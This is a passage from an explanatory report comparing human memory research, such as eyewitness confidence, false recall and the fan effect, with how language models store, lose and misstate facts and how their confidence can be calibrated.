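A model might even mistake its own invention for information from the user. In Ranjan and colleagues' tests of reality monitoring, most of the models could hardly tell the words they had generated from those in the prompt after ten or twenty pairs. The tests didn't cover birthdays, but a long conversation about someone's life would give a model many chances to make the same error.

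Repeating a question sometimes makes a model stick to its answer and sometimes makes it change it. The repetition can suggest that the first answer was wrong, especially if the user adds "Are you sure?", and the model may then switch to another date that could be just as wrong. In either case, starting a new conversation without any saved notes removes the effect completely, whereas people can't delete the memory of having given an answer.

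### When an answer survives in notes

Programs that summarise the older part of a long conversation, a process called compaction, have to do it again when space next runs out. A model working from its third summary is rather like a person who remembers the last time they told a story better than the event itself.

Dennis and colleagues compared repeated compaction with writing the information into the model's weights. They used ten software-development conversations, each 50,000 to 65,000 tokens long, and 1,146 questions about their contents. For compaction, they cut each conversation to about a sixth of its length, added around 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project, and did this three times. The model then answered questions about the original conversation from the remaining text.

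For the alternative, another model read the original conversation and the later ones and extracted facts from them. It wrote about twenty short practice conversations for each fact, and the team trained the model under test on these. That model then answered the questions with no notes at all. Its scores were as follows:

| What the questions were about | No conversation | After three compactions | Written to the weights | Full conversation |
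|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences | 31.8% | 62.0% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| Lessons from earlier mistakes | 9.1% | 36.3% | 74.6% | 93.0% |
| Facts about the project | 7.7% | 31.5% | 78.2% | 89.3% |
| All questions | 11.8% | 36.8% | 80.4% | 90.1% |

The model could answer 11.8 per cent of the questions without seeing the conversation, so the fairest comparison is the share of the remaining gap that each method closes. Compaction closed 32 per cent of the gap, and training closed 88 per cent. Most of the loss from compaction came in the first round, when the score fell from 90.1 to 43.2 per cent. The next two rounds lowered it by another 6.4 points.

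This doesn't show that weights hold information better than text does. The training method used about 18,000 practice conversations for each original one, all based on facts extracted from the full text, whereas the summaries had to leave most of the text out. A searchable file of the same extracted facts might have done just as well. The team also chose the training length that scored best on the test questions, which probably inflates the result a little.

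The study measured how much the model lost, but false statements can also survive. If a model invents a birthday early in a conversation, the summary may read "Kalai's birthday: 3 July", with no sign that the model made up the date. The next summary can copy this line after the original exchange is gone, along with any doubts the user expressed. The training method may reinforce an invented fact even more, because if the extracting model picks up the date, it will write twenty practice conversations that all treat it as true.

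### When an answer returns in training

Training a language model on its own output is the closest equivalent to recall changing its stored knowledge. Even then, recall alone doesn't change that knowledge, because a developer has to choose which outputs to use and run the training.

Zhang and colleagues developed a method of this kind for moving information from the context into the weights. The model reads a document, writes questions that might come up later, and answers them with the document still available. A copy of the model then learns to give the same answers without the document. After fifty factual changes in a row, a model with 14 billion weights kept 88.9 per cent of the improvement the documents had given it, and 99.8 per cent of its original performance on other material. Because the copy learns from what the model wrote while reading, it would presumably also learn any misreading.

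Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used a model's own output to keep it from forgetting old things while it learned new ones. Before the new training, they had the model generate text freely, and during training they added a penalty for changing its predictions on that text. A tiny model that learned four tasks in turn, such as adding and sorting digits, forgot the earlier tasks under ordinary training but kept them all with this method. The method also prevented almost all forgetting in a small Llama model learning a language for designing computer chips. It worked less well in models with little spare capacity.

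A short calculation shows why such training leaves a model's answers unchanged. Suppose the model assigns each possible birthday *d* a probability *p*(*d*), and a developer trains it on a very large, unselected sample of its own answers. If the new probabilities are *q*(*d*), the average penalty is −Σ *p*(*d*) log *q*(*d*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. A model that gave 3 July as the answer 30 per cent of the time would therefore continue to do so. Marek and colleagues measured whether old knowledge survived, but by this reasoning their method should preserve a false birthday as well as a true fact, such as the capital of Norway.

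Selecting which answers to train on changes the result. If the developer keeps only the most common answer to each question, and that answer is 3 July, training pushes the probability of this wrong date from 0.3 towards 1, although nobody has added any evidence for it. Keeping only answers that agree with a reliable source would make the mistake less likely.

Repeated training on small samples of a model's own answers can, by chance, make it repeat an error more consistently, even when nobody prefers that error. In a simplified case, without the other text and complications of real training, the developer collects *N* answers, trains the model until its probabilities exactly match their proportions, and then starts again with the new model. In each round, the probability that two randomly chosen answers differ shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/*N*. With ten answers per round, it falls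 to about 12 per cent of its original value after twenty rounds. By then, the model will usually give one date almost every time. The chance that this date is 3 July is still the original 30 per cent, so the model has become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

### Facts that later training hides

Training on new material can also affect facts that the material never mentions. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by training a small Qwen model on twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In some runs, they trained the model repeatedly on the same statement of each fact in two formats. In others, they used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

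After training on the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1 per cent of the questions about the first nineteen if it had been trained on repeated statements, and 46 per cent if it had been trained on varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 per cent.

Whether the model retained an old fact depended mainly on how it learned later facts, and little on how it had learned the old one. In a further experiment, the team separately varied the training for one fact and for the ten that followed it. The model answered 7.8 to 9.0 per cent of the questions about the original fact when the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44.2 to 47.8 per cent when they came as varied examples. However, the team did not control how much each method changed the weights, and the repeated statements changed them more.

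The forgotten facts had not disappeared entirely. O'Neill and colleagues examined 54 cases from the runs with repeated statements in which the model failed every question about a fact. In the median case, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a sentence stating the fact kept 69 per cent of its original gain. If the first training had raised this logarithm by 10, for example, the sentence would still be about a thousand times as probable as before the model learned it.

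In 68.8 per cent of its wrong answers about these facts, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later. These errors seem very similar to those of the students who recalled objects from the second set when asked about the first. But a reminder increased the students' errors, whereas the model's errors came from training on other facts. The researchers also questioned the model about each new fact during the experiment, but those questions could not have changed its weights.

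The team stops short of concluding that the old facts were intact and the model couldn't retrieve them, since a sentence can remain fairly probable even if no prompt will make the model produce it. Training on twenty invented facts may also make similar-sounding sentences more probable in general. There were signs of wider damage too, as the model's average score on general tests fell from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent even after training on varied examples.

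In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that a model can lose access to facts it still stores. They trained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people. The groups had no possible answers in common, so nobody in the first group shared a home town with anyone in the second. Once the model had learned both groups, they trained it only on new people, whose answers all came from the second group's set. The model's recall of the first group collapsed. As it learned about the new people, much of that recall came back, although the training text still included nothing about the first group. Recall of the first group then declined slowly.

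The collapse happened because the model quickly learned that answers now came from the second set of biographies. Questions about different people look alike, so this shifted its activations for everyone in the same direction. A transformer rescales its activations to a standard size before choosing an answer, so the shared shift shrinks the part specific to each person. If the shift has size *s* and the specific part has size *σ*, at right angles to it, the specific part ends up as *σ*/√(*s*² + *σ*²) of the total. This fraction is 1 with no shift and about 0.32 when the shift is three times as large as the specific part.

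At first, the shift helps the model with the new people, because the model has not yet learned facts about each one and only needs to pick from the right set. Once it has learned who lives where, the shift obscures those details too. Further training therefore reduces the shift, and the facts about the first group become readable again. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared change from the model's output, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

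The researchers found a similar pattern in OLMo 2, a pretrained model with about a billion weights. It recovered its old facts while learning random facts about invented people, but not while learning which companies made certain real products. A car's name suggests a carmaker, so the shared shift remained useful and training never removed it. Even then, removing one direction from the change to each set of weights restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction had no effect. The researchers tested only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts may have differed in other ways.

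Psychologists have long distinguished between information that is missing from memory and information that a person can't currently reach. The dispute about reconsolidation depends partly on this distinction, and Schroyens and colleagues say that behaviour alone usually can't settle it. With a language model, researchers can change the weights and see whether the fact returns. This directly tests whether access was lost, at least when the change itself contains no information about the missing answer.

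### Does repeated questioning harden an error?

For a language model, the answer depends on what happens to its outputs between questions. Here, an error hardens if the model gives the same wrong answer more often than it did at the start:

| Where the user asks again | What remains from earlier answers | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh chat each time, with no saved notes | Nothing | The same mix of answers, apart from chance |
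| One long chat | The earlier answers and the user's reactions | The error may harden or give way, but the effect ends with the chat |
| A fresh chat, after developers have trained the model on its own answers | Changes to the weights | The error may harden, stay the same or fade, depending on which answers the developers kept, and the effect lasts into new chats |

Someone testing whether repeated questioning has strengthened a model's error should ask the question in several new conversations with any memory feature turned off, since saved notes can carry over information from earlier chats. They also need results from before the repeated questioning began. Without those, getting the same wrong birthday in 95 of 100 new conversations doesn't show that the questioning strengthened the error, because the model could have given that answer just as often from the start.

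## Check what a confidence signal measures

When a language model gave 3 July as Adam Kalai's birthday, nothing in the answer suggested doubt. Yet on two further attempts it gave two other dates, so in another sense it had hardly any confidence in 3 July. (According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the real date is in autumn, so the model also got the season wrong three times.)

In memory research, confidence is a person's judgment of how likely their recollection is to be correct, often given as a number from 0 to 100. Psychologists may also ask for "remember" or "know" judgments, as Roediger and McDermott did. Language model researchers use "confidence" for at least four measurements, which can give different results for the same answer. A finding about human confidence may apply to one measurement but not the others.

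### When a witness's confidence is a good guide

Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, report that in staged crimes and real police cases, adult eyewitnesses' confidence is strongly related to their accuracy the first time police test them, provided the test is done properly. A proper line-up has one suspect and several similar-looking people known to be innocent, and is run by someone who does not influence the choice. The witness must also say at once how sure they are. Courts in the United States have become wary of confident eyewitnesses, and Wixted and Wells argue that this is the wrong lesson to draw from wrongful convictions. Between 1989 and 2016, DNA tests overturned 349 such convictions, and mistaken eyewitnesses played a part in more than 70 per cent of them.

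When Jennifer Thompson first picked out Ronald Cotton's photograph as that of the man who had raped her, she hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." Her confidence grew after the police told her she had chosen well, and she identified him confidently at his trial in 1985. Her initial hesitation was a sign that she might be wrong, but the jury relied on her later confidence. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In most DNA exonerations involving a mistaken eyewitness, the witness had also been unsure at first.

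Wixted and Wells conclude that low confidence on a first test signals a high risk of error even if the police run the test badly, but high confidence is reassuring only if they run it well. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund are more optimistic. In a commentary described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, they point to evidence in the same data that confidence can indicate accuracy even on badly run tests.

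### When confidence points the wrong way

In *Positive and Negative Correlations Between Confidence and Accuracy for the Same Events* (2014), DeSoto and Roediger had people study words from several categories, then take a recognition test and rate their confidence. Greater confidence went with greater accuracy for studied words, but the correlation was zero or negative for unstudied words from the same categories.

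In *Resolving the reversal paradox of memory confidence*, Masset and Kepecs use a single rule to explain why confident answers tend to be right for words people have heard and wrong for words they have not. Suppose that the more familiar a word seems, the more readily and confidently people call it old. The most familiar words then get confident "old" answers, which are correct if people heard the words and wrong if they did not. This explanation is simpler than supposing that people's sense of confidence works for true memories and is broken for false ones.

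Masset and Kepecs tested their account on a companion study, in which people heard 150 words from ten lists and then judged 300 words, half of them new. The same lures tended to mislead different people. For lures closely related to the lists, one group's accuracy on each word correlated at .72 with another group's. Across all the words people called old, whether studied or not, higher confidence still went with higher accuracy.

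Koriat (2018) found a similar reversal across 16 experiments with two-choice questions from several domains. More confident answers were more often right on questions that most people got right, but more often wrong on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat argues that confidence usually tracks accuracy because people are well adapted to the world, so a representative set of questions contains few that mislead the majority.

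Studying related material can raise confidence while lowering accuracy. In *Studying related pictures can reduce accuracy, but increase confidence* (Chandler, 1994), people saw a picture of one lake and later had to pick it out from a pair that included a new lake. Those who had also studied a third lake often chose less accurately but with more confidence, even though the third lake was not one of the options. Confident errors can also be hard to correct. In *Often Wrong but Never in Doubt* (DeSoto, 2011), giving people feedback and another chance to study the words generally eliminated confident false alarms, but other attempts to reduce them were less successful.

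The reversal depends on which questions the experimenter picks, so it should also occur in language models, whatever their memory is like. If confidence is measured by how often a model repeats an answer, it would look worse than useless on a test made up of questions where the model's most common answer is wrong, and excellent for the same model on a test of easy questions.

### A small example of calibration

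Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. To measure it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. In this invented example, a model has answered 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 20 points too high |
| 60% | 30 | 18 (60%) | None |
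| 30% | 20 | 8 (40%) | 10 points too low |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of answers in each bin. Here it is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

A signal can have a low ECE and still not help anyone decide which answers to check. If the model had given 61 per cent confidence for every answer, its ECE would be 0, because 61 of the 100 answers were correct. To help with that decision, a signal has to discriminate, meaning that it is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

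The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The invented model scores 0.247. A constant confidence of 61 per cent would score slightly better, at 0.238, because the model's calibration errors raise its score by more than its weak discrimination lowers it.

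### Four signals for one answer

Suppose someone asks a model where a nineteenth-century engineer was born, and the model answers "Oslo". The correct answer is Bergen. The engineer and all the numbers are invented:

| Signal | Value for "Oslo" | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 50% | How likely the model was to write this word |
| Agreement across samples | 90% | How often repeated answers mean the same city |
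| Stated confidence | 75% | What the model writes when someone asks how sure it is |
| Probe on activations | 20% | How likely the answer is to be right, judging by the model's internal state |

The token probability comes directly from the model's output. For an answer of several tokens, the program multiplies their probabilities. If "3" has a probability of 0.3 and "July" has a probability of 0.5 after "3", then "3 July" has a probability of 0.15. Long answers therefore get low values even when they are right, so researchers often average the log probabilities instead. In the example, the model also gave a probability of 40 per cent to "Kristiania", an older name for Oslo, so the probability of either name alone understates the probability the model gave to the city. Many companies do not give users access to these probabilities.

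To measure agreement, a researcher asks the same question several times in new conversations and groups the answers by meaning, usually using another model. Ten answers might include five of "Oslo", four of "Kristiania" and one of "Bergen", so nine of the ten name the same city. A related measure, semantic entropy, is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. It is 0 when all the answers agree, about 0.33 for the ten answers above, and about 1.10 for the three different birthdays the model gave Kalai.

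Disagreement between a model's answers to the same question can expose answers that it makes up afresh each time. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. They also show that small samples exaggerate agreement. For example, each of the three birthdays given for Kalai makes up a third of the answers, even if the model would hardly ever give that date again. To correct for this, they pick the most common answer from one batch and measure its share in another. Across five commercial models and three sets of open-ended questions, that share was better calibrated than stated confidence in the large majority of comparisons.

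Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect and works with any chatbot, but it can depend on how the researcher asks. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) isolates one influence by presenting the same answer as either the model's own or the user's, then asking the model how confident it is. As the title indicates, models tend to be too confident in answers presented as their own.

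Training a probe requires many answers already marked right or wrong. The probe learns a weighted sum *z* of the model's activations and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*). A *z* of −1.4 gives the 20 per cent in the example. The probe is the only signal in that example that suggests an error, but it might have learned only that answers about obscure people are usually wrong. In that case, it would have given "Bergen" an equally low probability. A probe trained on trivia may also do badly on other kinds of question.

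The example can't show which signal is best calibrated. Answers given with well-calibrated 90 per cent confidence should still be wrong one time in ten, and this could be one of those wrong answers.

### How training changes the signals

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether their own proposed answers were true and measured the probability of the word "True". According to *Not One Belief* (2026), this probability was fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks with a single question and answer. The 2022 study is often cited for showing that token probabilities are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

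Ordinary training on text pushes a model somewhat towards calibration. Suppose a certain kind of question has two possible answers, and the one the evidence favours is right 70 per cent of the time. If the model gives that answer a probability *p*, its average penalty is −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*). This is 0.61 when *p* is 0.7 and 0.93 when *p* is 0.95, so training discourages overconfidence.

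Later training on people's ratings can remove this incentive. If raters give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, the average score is 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 1, so the best policy is to give the likelier answer every time. Developers usually limit how far the model can move from its earlier probabilities, which stops it short of certainty. Real ratings also reflect much besides accuracy, and scoring that rewards guessing can add to the problem.

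*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kapoor and colleagues as evidence that training on human feedback distorts a model's internal probabilities. But the four signals need not deteriorate together. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence models trained this way stated in words could be better calibrated than their probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), which reports this result, adds that stated confidence is still systematically too high when researchers simply ask for it. A finding that post-training harms "calibration" may therefore apply to token probabilities but not to the confidence a model states to users.

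### Where stated confidence comes from

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence is only more generated text, because the model learns how people express confidence and not how often they are right when they do. If so, a stated confidence of "90 per cent" would not measure how likely the model's answer is to be correct.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights, answer trivia questions and then choose a confidence category. They replaced the activations at the line break just after the answer, which comes before any request for a confidence rating, with those from a low-confidence answer. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Blocking the model's attention to the question and answer when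 it gave its rating made little difference. The model had apparently assessed its confidence by the end of the answer and retrieved that assessment later.

Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38 per cent, so this assessment was more than a report of those probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues, who work for Google DeepMind, the developer of Gemma, describe it as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

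The richer signal was not more accurate, though. Given one right and one wrong answer, the average token probability would rank the right one higher about 75 per cent of the time, and stated confidence about 71 per cent. In a much smaller Gemma model with 4 billion weights, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* found stated confidence uninformative, although a measure based on the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better. A model can therefore contain useful information about accuracy that does not affect the confidence it states. The same paper describes Miao and Ungar's finding that activations encode stated confidence and calibration along perpendicular directions.

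Some of the excess confidence can be traced to specific parts of a model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two models with about 3 billion weights. The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the correct one, and asked how confident it was. In some cases, the model was much less confident in the correct answer than in its own wrong one. The researchers used these cases to find a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that raised stated confidence.

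Adjusting these components cut the Llama model's ECE from 0.570 to 0.020 on one set of factual questions, with a Brier score of 0.161. A low ECE is possible even when confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that was right 20 per cent of the time and whose confidence was always 20 per cent would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. A weaker adjustment gave a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146. The stronger adjustment may therefore have corrected the average confidence partly by erasing useful differences between answers.

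### How well newer models judge themselves

*ConfidenceBench* asked 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Someone who guessed at random among four options and said "25 per cent" each time would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of the newest.

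One of the four categories comes close to testing parametric knowledge. It asks for exact words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter novel. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident here. Several models from OpenAI and Google refused to answer such questions, often citing copyright, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random guess with 25 per cent confidence, so the results in this category partly reflect company policy. The better models were underconfident on questions whose answers nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They often gave 25 per cent confidence but were right more often than that.

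The same company's models can appear well calibrated on one kind of task and poorly calibrated on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol answered 97.1 per cent of questions about charts correctly, with an average stated confidence of 97.9. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate, but its average confidence was 89.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.3 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 97.8. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open conjectures in geometry and analysis. On average, the model put its chance of resolving them at 61.7 per cent, but it resolved only 10.3 per cent.

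The model resolved nine open conjectures, a remarkable result, but its confidence scores implied that it would resolve more than fifty. Its ECE of 0.513 is almost exactly the difference between its average confidence and its success rate, so its confidence must have been too high in practically every bin. A constant confidence of 10 per cent would have given a Brier score of about 0.09 instead of 0.351.

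Neither of these tests involves stored facts, because the models could see the charts and the conjectures had no known answers. But they show that a good record on one kind of question is weak evidence of a good record on another. Even the newest models need a reliable warning signal for facts, because the highest accuracy on *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, is 68 per cent, achieved by Claude Fable 5.1.

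### Errors that look certain

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that models sometimes hallucinate with high certainty even though they have the correct knowledge. These errors were consistent across models and sets of questions. *HACK* (2025) likewise found that such errors form a consistent group and are not just noise. No threshold on the certainty measure would remove them without also rejecting many correct answers.

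*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors by whether rewording the question, changing the instructions or changing how the program picks words can produce the right answer. If any of these changes does, the original error is called a semantic illusion, after the question about Moses and the ark. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, the error is called a confabulation. "Confident" here means only that the model did not express uncertainty, which is a looser standard than a high probability.

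Their re-examination of 14 existing methods suggests that different signals detect different errors. Stated confidence worked best for answers in which the model expressed doubt, agreement across samples for semantic illusions, and internal activations for confabulations. Methods meant to detect hallucinations flagged openly doubtful answers more often than confident errors, although readers are more likely to miss the confident errors.

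The division between semantic illusions and confabulations depends on how easy an answer is to guess. Kim and colleagues used 30 rewordings and counted the knowledge as "accessible" if the model answered even one correctly. For the median semantic illusion, one of their two main models was right on only 17 per cent of rewordings and the other on 13 per cent. Thirty random guesses would include the right birth month about 93 per cent of the time, and the exact birthday about 8 per cent of the time. So a wrong month could easily count as an illusion, and a wrong date as a confabulation, even if the model had no stored knowledge of either.

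### Is a confident hallucination like a "remembered" word?

The students at Rice often said, wrongly, that they remembered hearing *sleep*. Someone who has read about their vivid errors may think a model is doing the same thing when it confidently states a wrong birthday. In people, the experience of remembering seems to increase confidence. *Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition, and Confidence in Its Accuracy?* reports that this experience affected confidence more strongly than accuracy did.

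The comparison works only if a model has an internal counterpart of that experience and the model's confidence depends on it. The assessment that Kumaran and colleagues found seems to measure how well an answer fits a question, and their experiments don't connect it to a record of having read the answer. The trace of recent training that Krasheninnikov and colleagues detected might be such a counterpart, but they did not claim that models ordinarily use it.

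If someone asks the model for more about the engineer's birth in Oslo, it may name a street, a church and a midwife. These details are also generated text, and each could be wrong. The full story can't be more probable than the claim that the engineer was born in Oslo, though it may be much more convincing. People are poor at using such clues even when judging other people's memories. In *Do False Memories Look Real?*, people watched videos of others describing emotional memories and tried to tell which were false, and none of the cues they relied on was consistently related to whether they were right.

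A defender of the analogy can reply that people also infer their confidence from cues, such as how easily an answer comes to mind, rather than reading it directly from memory. *A Bayesian Inference Model for Metamemory* describes this process mathematically, with confidence depending partly on the experience of processing an item. In its simulations of recognition tests, when that experience closely matched the strength of the memory, confidence was higher for wrong answers as well as right ones. In that case, a misleading memory also produces a misleading feeling of ease, so people can't use the feeling to detect the mistake.

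Kumaran and colleagues make much the same point about language models. If a model's stated confidence came only from the signals that produced its answer, the model could not detect its own errors. The reply is therefore partly right, because people and models both judge answers from imperfect evidence, and the judgment fails when the evidence shares the answer's flaw. But the reply supports comparing hallucinations with answers that people are sure of without recollecting anything, not with the vivid experience of hearing a word that nobody said.

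### Which rules about confidence carry over

| Rule from research on people | Evidence in people | Evidence in models |
|---|---|---|
| Use the first judgment, before any feedback | Strong for eyewitnesses | Limited, from small models in conversation |
| Treat low confidence as a warning | Strong for eyewitnesses | Good for some models, but others give uninformative ratings |
| Be careful with high confidence when wrong answers closely resemble the truth | Good for word lists | Confident errors are common enough, but it is less clear that resemblance causes them |
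| Trust an answer more if it comes with vivid detail | Mixed | None |

It makes sense to prefer a first, unprompted judgment from both witnesses and language models, but for different reasons. A witness has only one first test, and anything that happens afterwards may change the memory or the confidence, whereas a frozen model can give a first judgment in every new conversation. The user should ask the question without suggesting an answer and request the confidence rating before commenting on the answer.

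People and models may also differ in what changes their confidence. Encouragement from the police made Thompson more certain. In *Not One Belief*, agreeing with a model or repeating the question hardly changed the probability it gave to its answer being true, but contradicting it with a wrong answer did. The confidence one small model stated in words changed mainly with the length of the conversation, not with the evidence. These results come from particular models and dialogues, so they are a better reason to start a new conversation than to accept a general theory of what sways a model.

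Repeating the question is far more useful with models than with people. Kim and colleagues found that about ten rewordings were enough for their classification of errors to stabilize. If the answers differ, as with Kalai's birthday, the user has good reason to reject them all. If they agree, the model is consistent, but the user still needs a source to check the answer.

Anyone relying on a model's stated confidence of 90 per cent should first check it on questions of the same kind with known answers. For birthdays, the test set should include obscure people, since a model may be well calibrated about presidents but not about computer scientists. A hundred answers given with 90 per cent confidence are enough for a rough check. If the model is well calibrated at that level, between 84 and 96 of them will usually be right.

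## Which predictions about association and familiarity carry over

Of the findings about human memory, those about association and familiarity are the most likely to hold for knowledge stored in a model's parameters. Facts that share a name may compete with each other, and a familiar name may make a wrong answer seem right, no matter how the facts were learned. Many other findings fail one of the checks because they depend on an event at a particular time, a record of the source, or a memory that changes when recalled.

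### Names with many associations

Suppose people learn that the lawyer is in the park, in the bank and in the church. The more places they have linked with the lawyer, the longer they take to confirm that they studied "the lawyer is in the park" and to reject a sentence they did not study. John Anderson reported this in 1974. Psychologists call it the fan effect, where the fan is the number of associations a person or place has.

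Anderson's theory of memory, ACT-R, explains the effect with a quantity called activation. The more activation a fact has, the easier it is to retrieve. When a question names a person and a place, the activation of the matching fact is

*A* = *B* + *W*(*S* − ln *f*₁) + *W*(*S* − ln *f*₂).

*B* reflects how much the fact has been used, *S* is the maximum strength of a link, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the fans of the person and the place. *W* is the share of a fixed amount of attention that the person and the place each get, so if the total is 1, *W* is ½. Raising both fans from 1 to 2 then lowers *A* by ln 2, or about 0.7, and raising both from 1 to 20 lowers it by about 3.0. The theory treats activation as the logarithm of the odds that someone will need the fact, so a loss of 3.0 cuts those odds to a twentieth.

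Cao and colleagues, who gave a GPT-4 model the DRM test, also tested it for a fan effect. They gave GPT-4.1 a list of 980 pairs, each linking an invented object to an invented place. Some names appeared in only one pair and others in as many as twenty. The model then judged whether each of 1,960 test pairs was on the list. Half were, and the other half recombined objects and places from different pairs. The team ran the test five times with new names, and compared the results with two human experiments, by Wickelgren and Corbett (1977) and by Reder and Ross (1983):

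| Who took the test | Associations per name | Studied pairs accepted | Recombined pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Wickelgren and Corbett | 1 to 2 | 98% to 90% | 3% to 7% |
| People, Reder and Ross | 1 to 4 | No consistent decline | 9% to 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 to 20 | 97.0% to 98.8% | 16.9% to 52.5% |

Like people, the model accepted more recombined pairs as the number of associations grew, with the rate rising from 16.9 to 52.5 per cent. The lower figure is imprecise, because the published rates imply that it comes from only about 124 recombined pairs, but chance can't explain a rise that large.

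The ACT-R formula fits this result poorly because it predicts weaker evidence for studied pairs as the fan grows. Cao and colleagues measured the evidence as the log odds the model gave to "old" over "new", and for studied pairs it rose from about 6.6 to 8.3. The errors arose because the average for recombined pairs went from −4.7, or about 110 to 1 against "old", to roughly even odds.

The team thinks that global matching, a rival family of memory theories, fits better. In these theories, a test pair's familiarity depends on its total similarity to everything on the list. A recombined pair whose names each have one association half-matches two studied pairs. If each name has twenty associations, the pair half-matches forty, and the total can be high enough for it to be mistaken for a studied pair. Half-matches also raise the total for studied pairs, which would explain why the model accepted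 slightly more of them too.

The length of the conversation had a similar effect. All the questions in a run were part of one conversation, so each question added another mention of two names. The model accepted 12.7 per cent of recombined pairs in the first seventh of the test and 64.9 per cent in the last seventh.

However, the list was in the prompt throughout, as in the DRM test, so the experiment does not show that facts in the weights compete in this way.

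In an earlier study, *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) indirectly tested the influence of knowledge stored in the weights. They gave models a list containing half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether a particular bird was on it. When the bird was missing, two of the six models were less sure of its absence if people consider it a typical bird, like a robin. The models can only have learned which birds are typical from training. But the pattern was clear only after the team excluded low-probability answers, and it did not appear for birds that were on the list.

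A fan effect is hard to test for in facts that models learn from ordinary text, because people and things with more associations also tend to be mentioned more often. Einstein has far more associations and mentions than most physicists, and models rarely get his birthday wrong. In ACT-R terms, *B* and the fan rise together. There is better evidence that similarity causes competition in the weights. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), training on facts about invented names that resembled real ones made models forget facts they had known, while training on even a million facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting.

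### Frequent facts that displace rare ones

People who studied Deese's word lists falsely recalled the words that the lists most strongly brought to mind. For facts stored in a language model, the analogy predicts that a strong association will displace a weaker one, even when the weaker one is correct. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) described such an effect, and Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how it grows in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025).

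In one of their training sets, five statements each described a different event in Dubai, and a sixth described an event in Istanbul. The researchers then asked the trained model where the sixth event took place and measured how often it answered "Dubai". They divided this by how often it correctly answered "Dubai" for the other five events to get a relative error rate, *R*. The prompt described the event without naming either city, so the answer had to come from the weights.

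They varied the ratio *P* of common to rare statements from 2:1 to 100:1 and found that *R* = *α* log(*P*/*P*₀), where *α* and *P*₀ are constants. Each tenfold increase in *P* therefore adds the same amount to the error rate, though the formula must fail when *P* is large enough, because the error rate can't exceed 100 per cent. They had fitted the formula to models trained on meaningless sequences of tokens, and then used it to predict the error rates for invented facts in ordinary language. Over all the quantities they varied, the predictions were off by an average of 8 per cent of the true rate.

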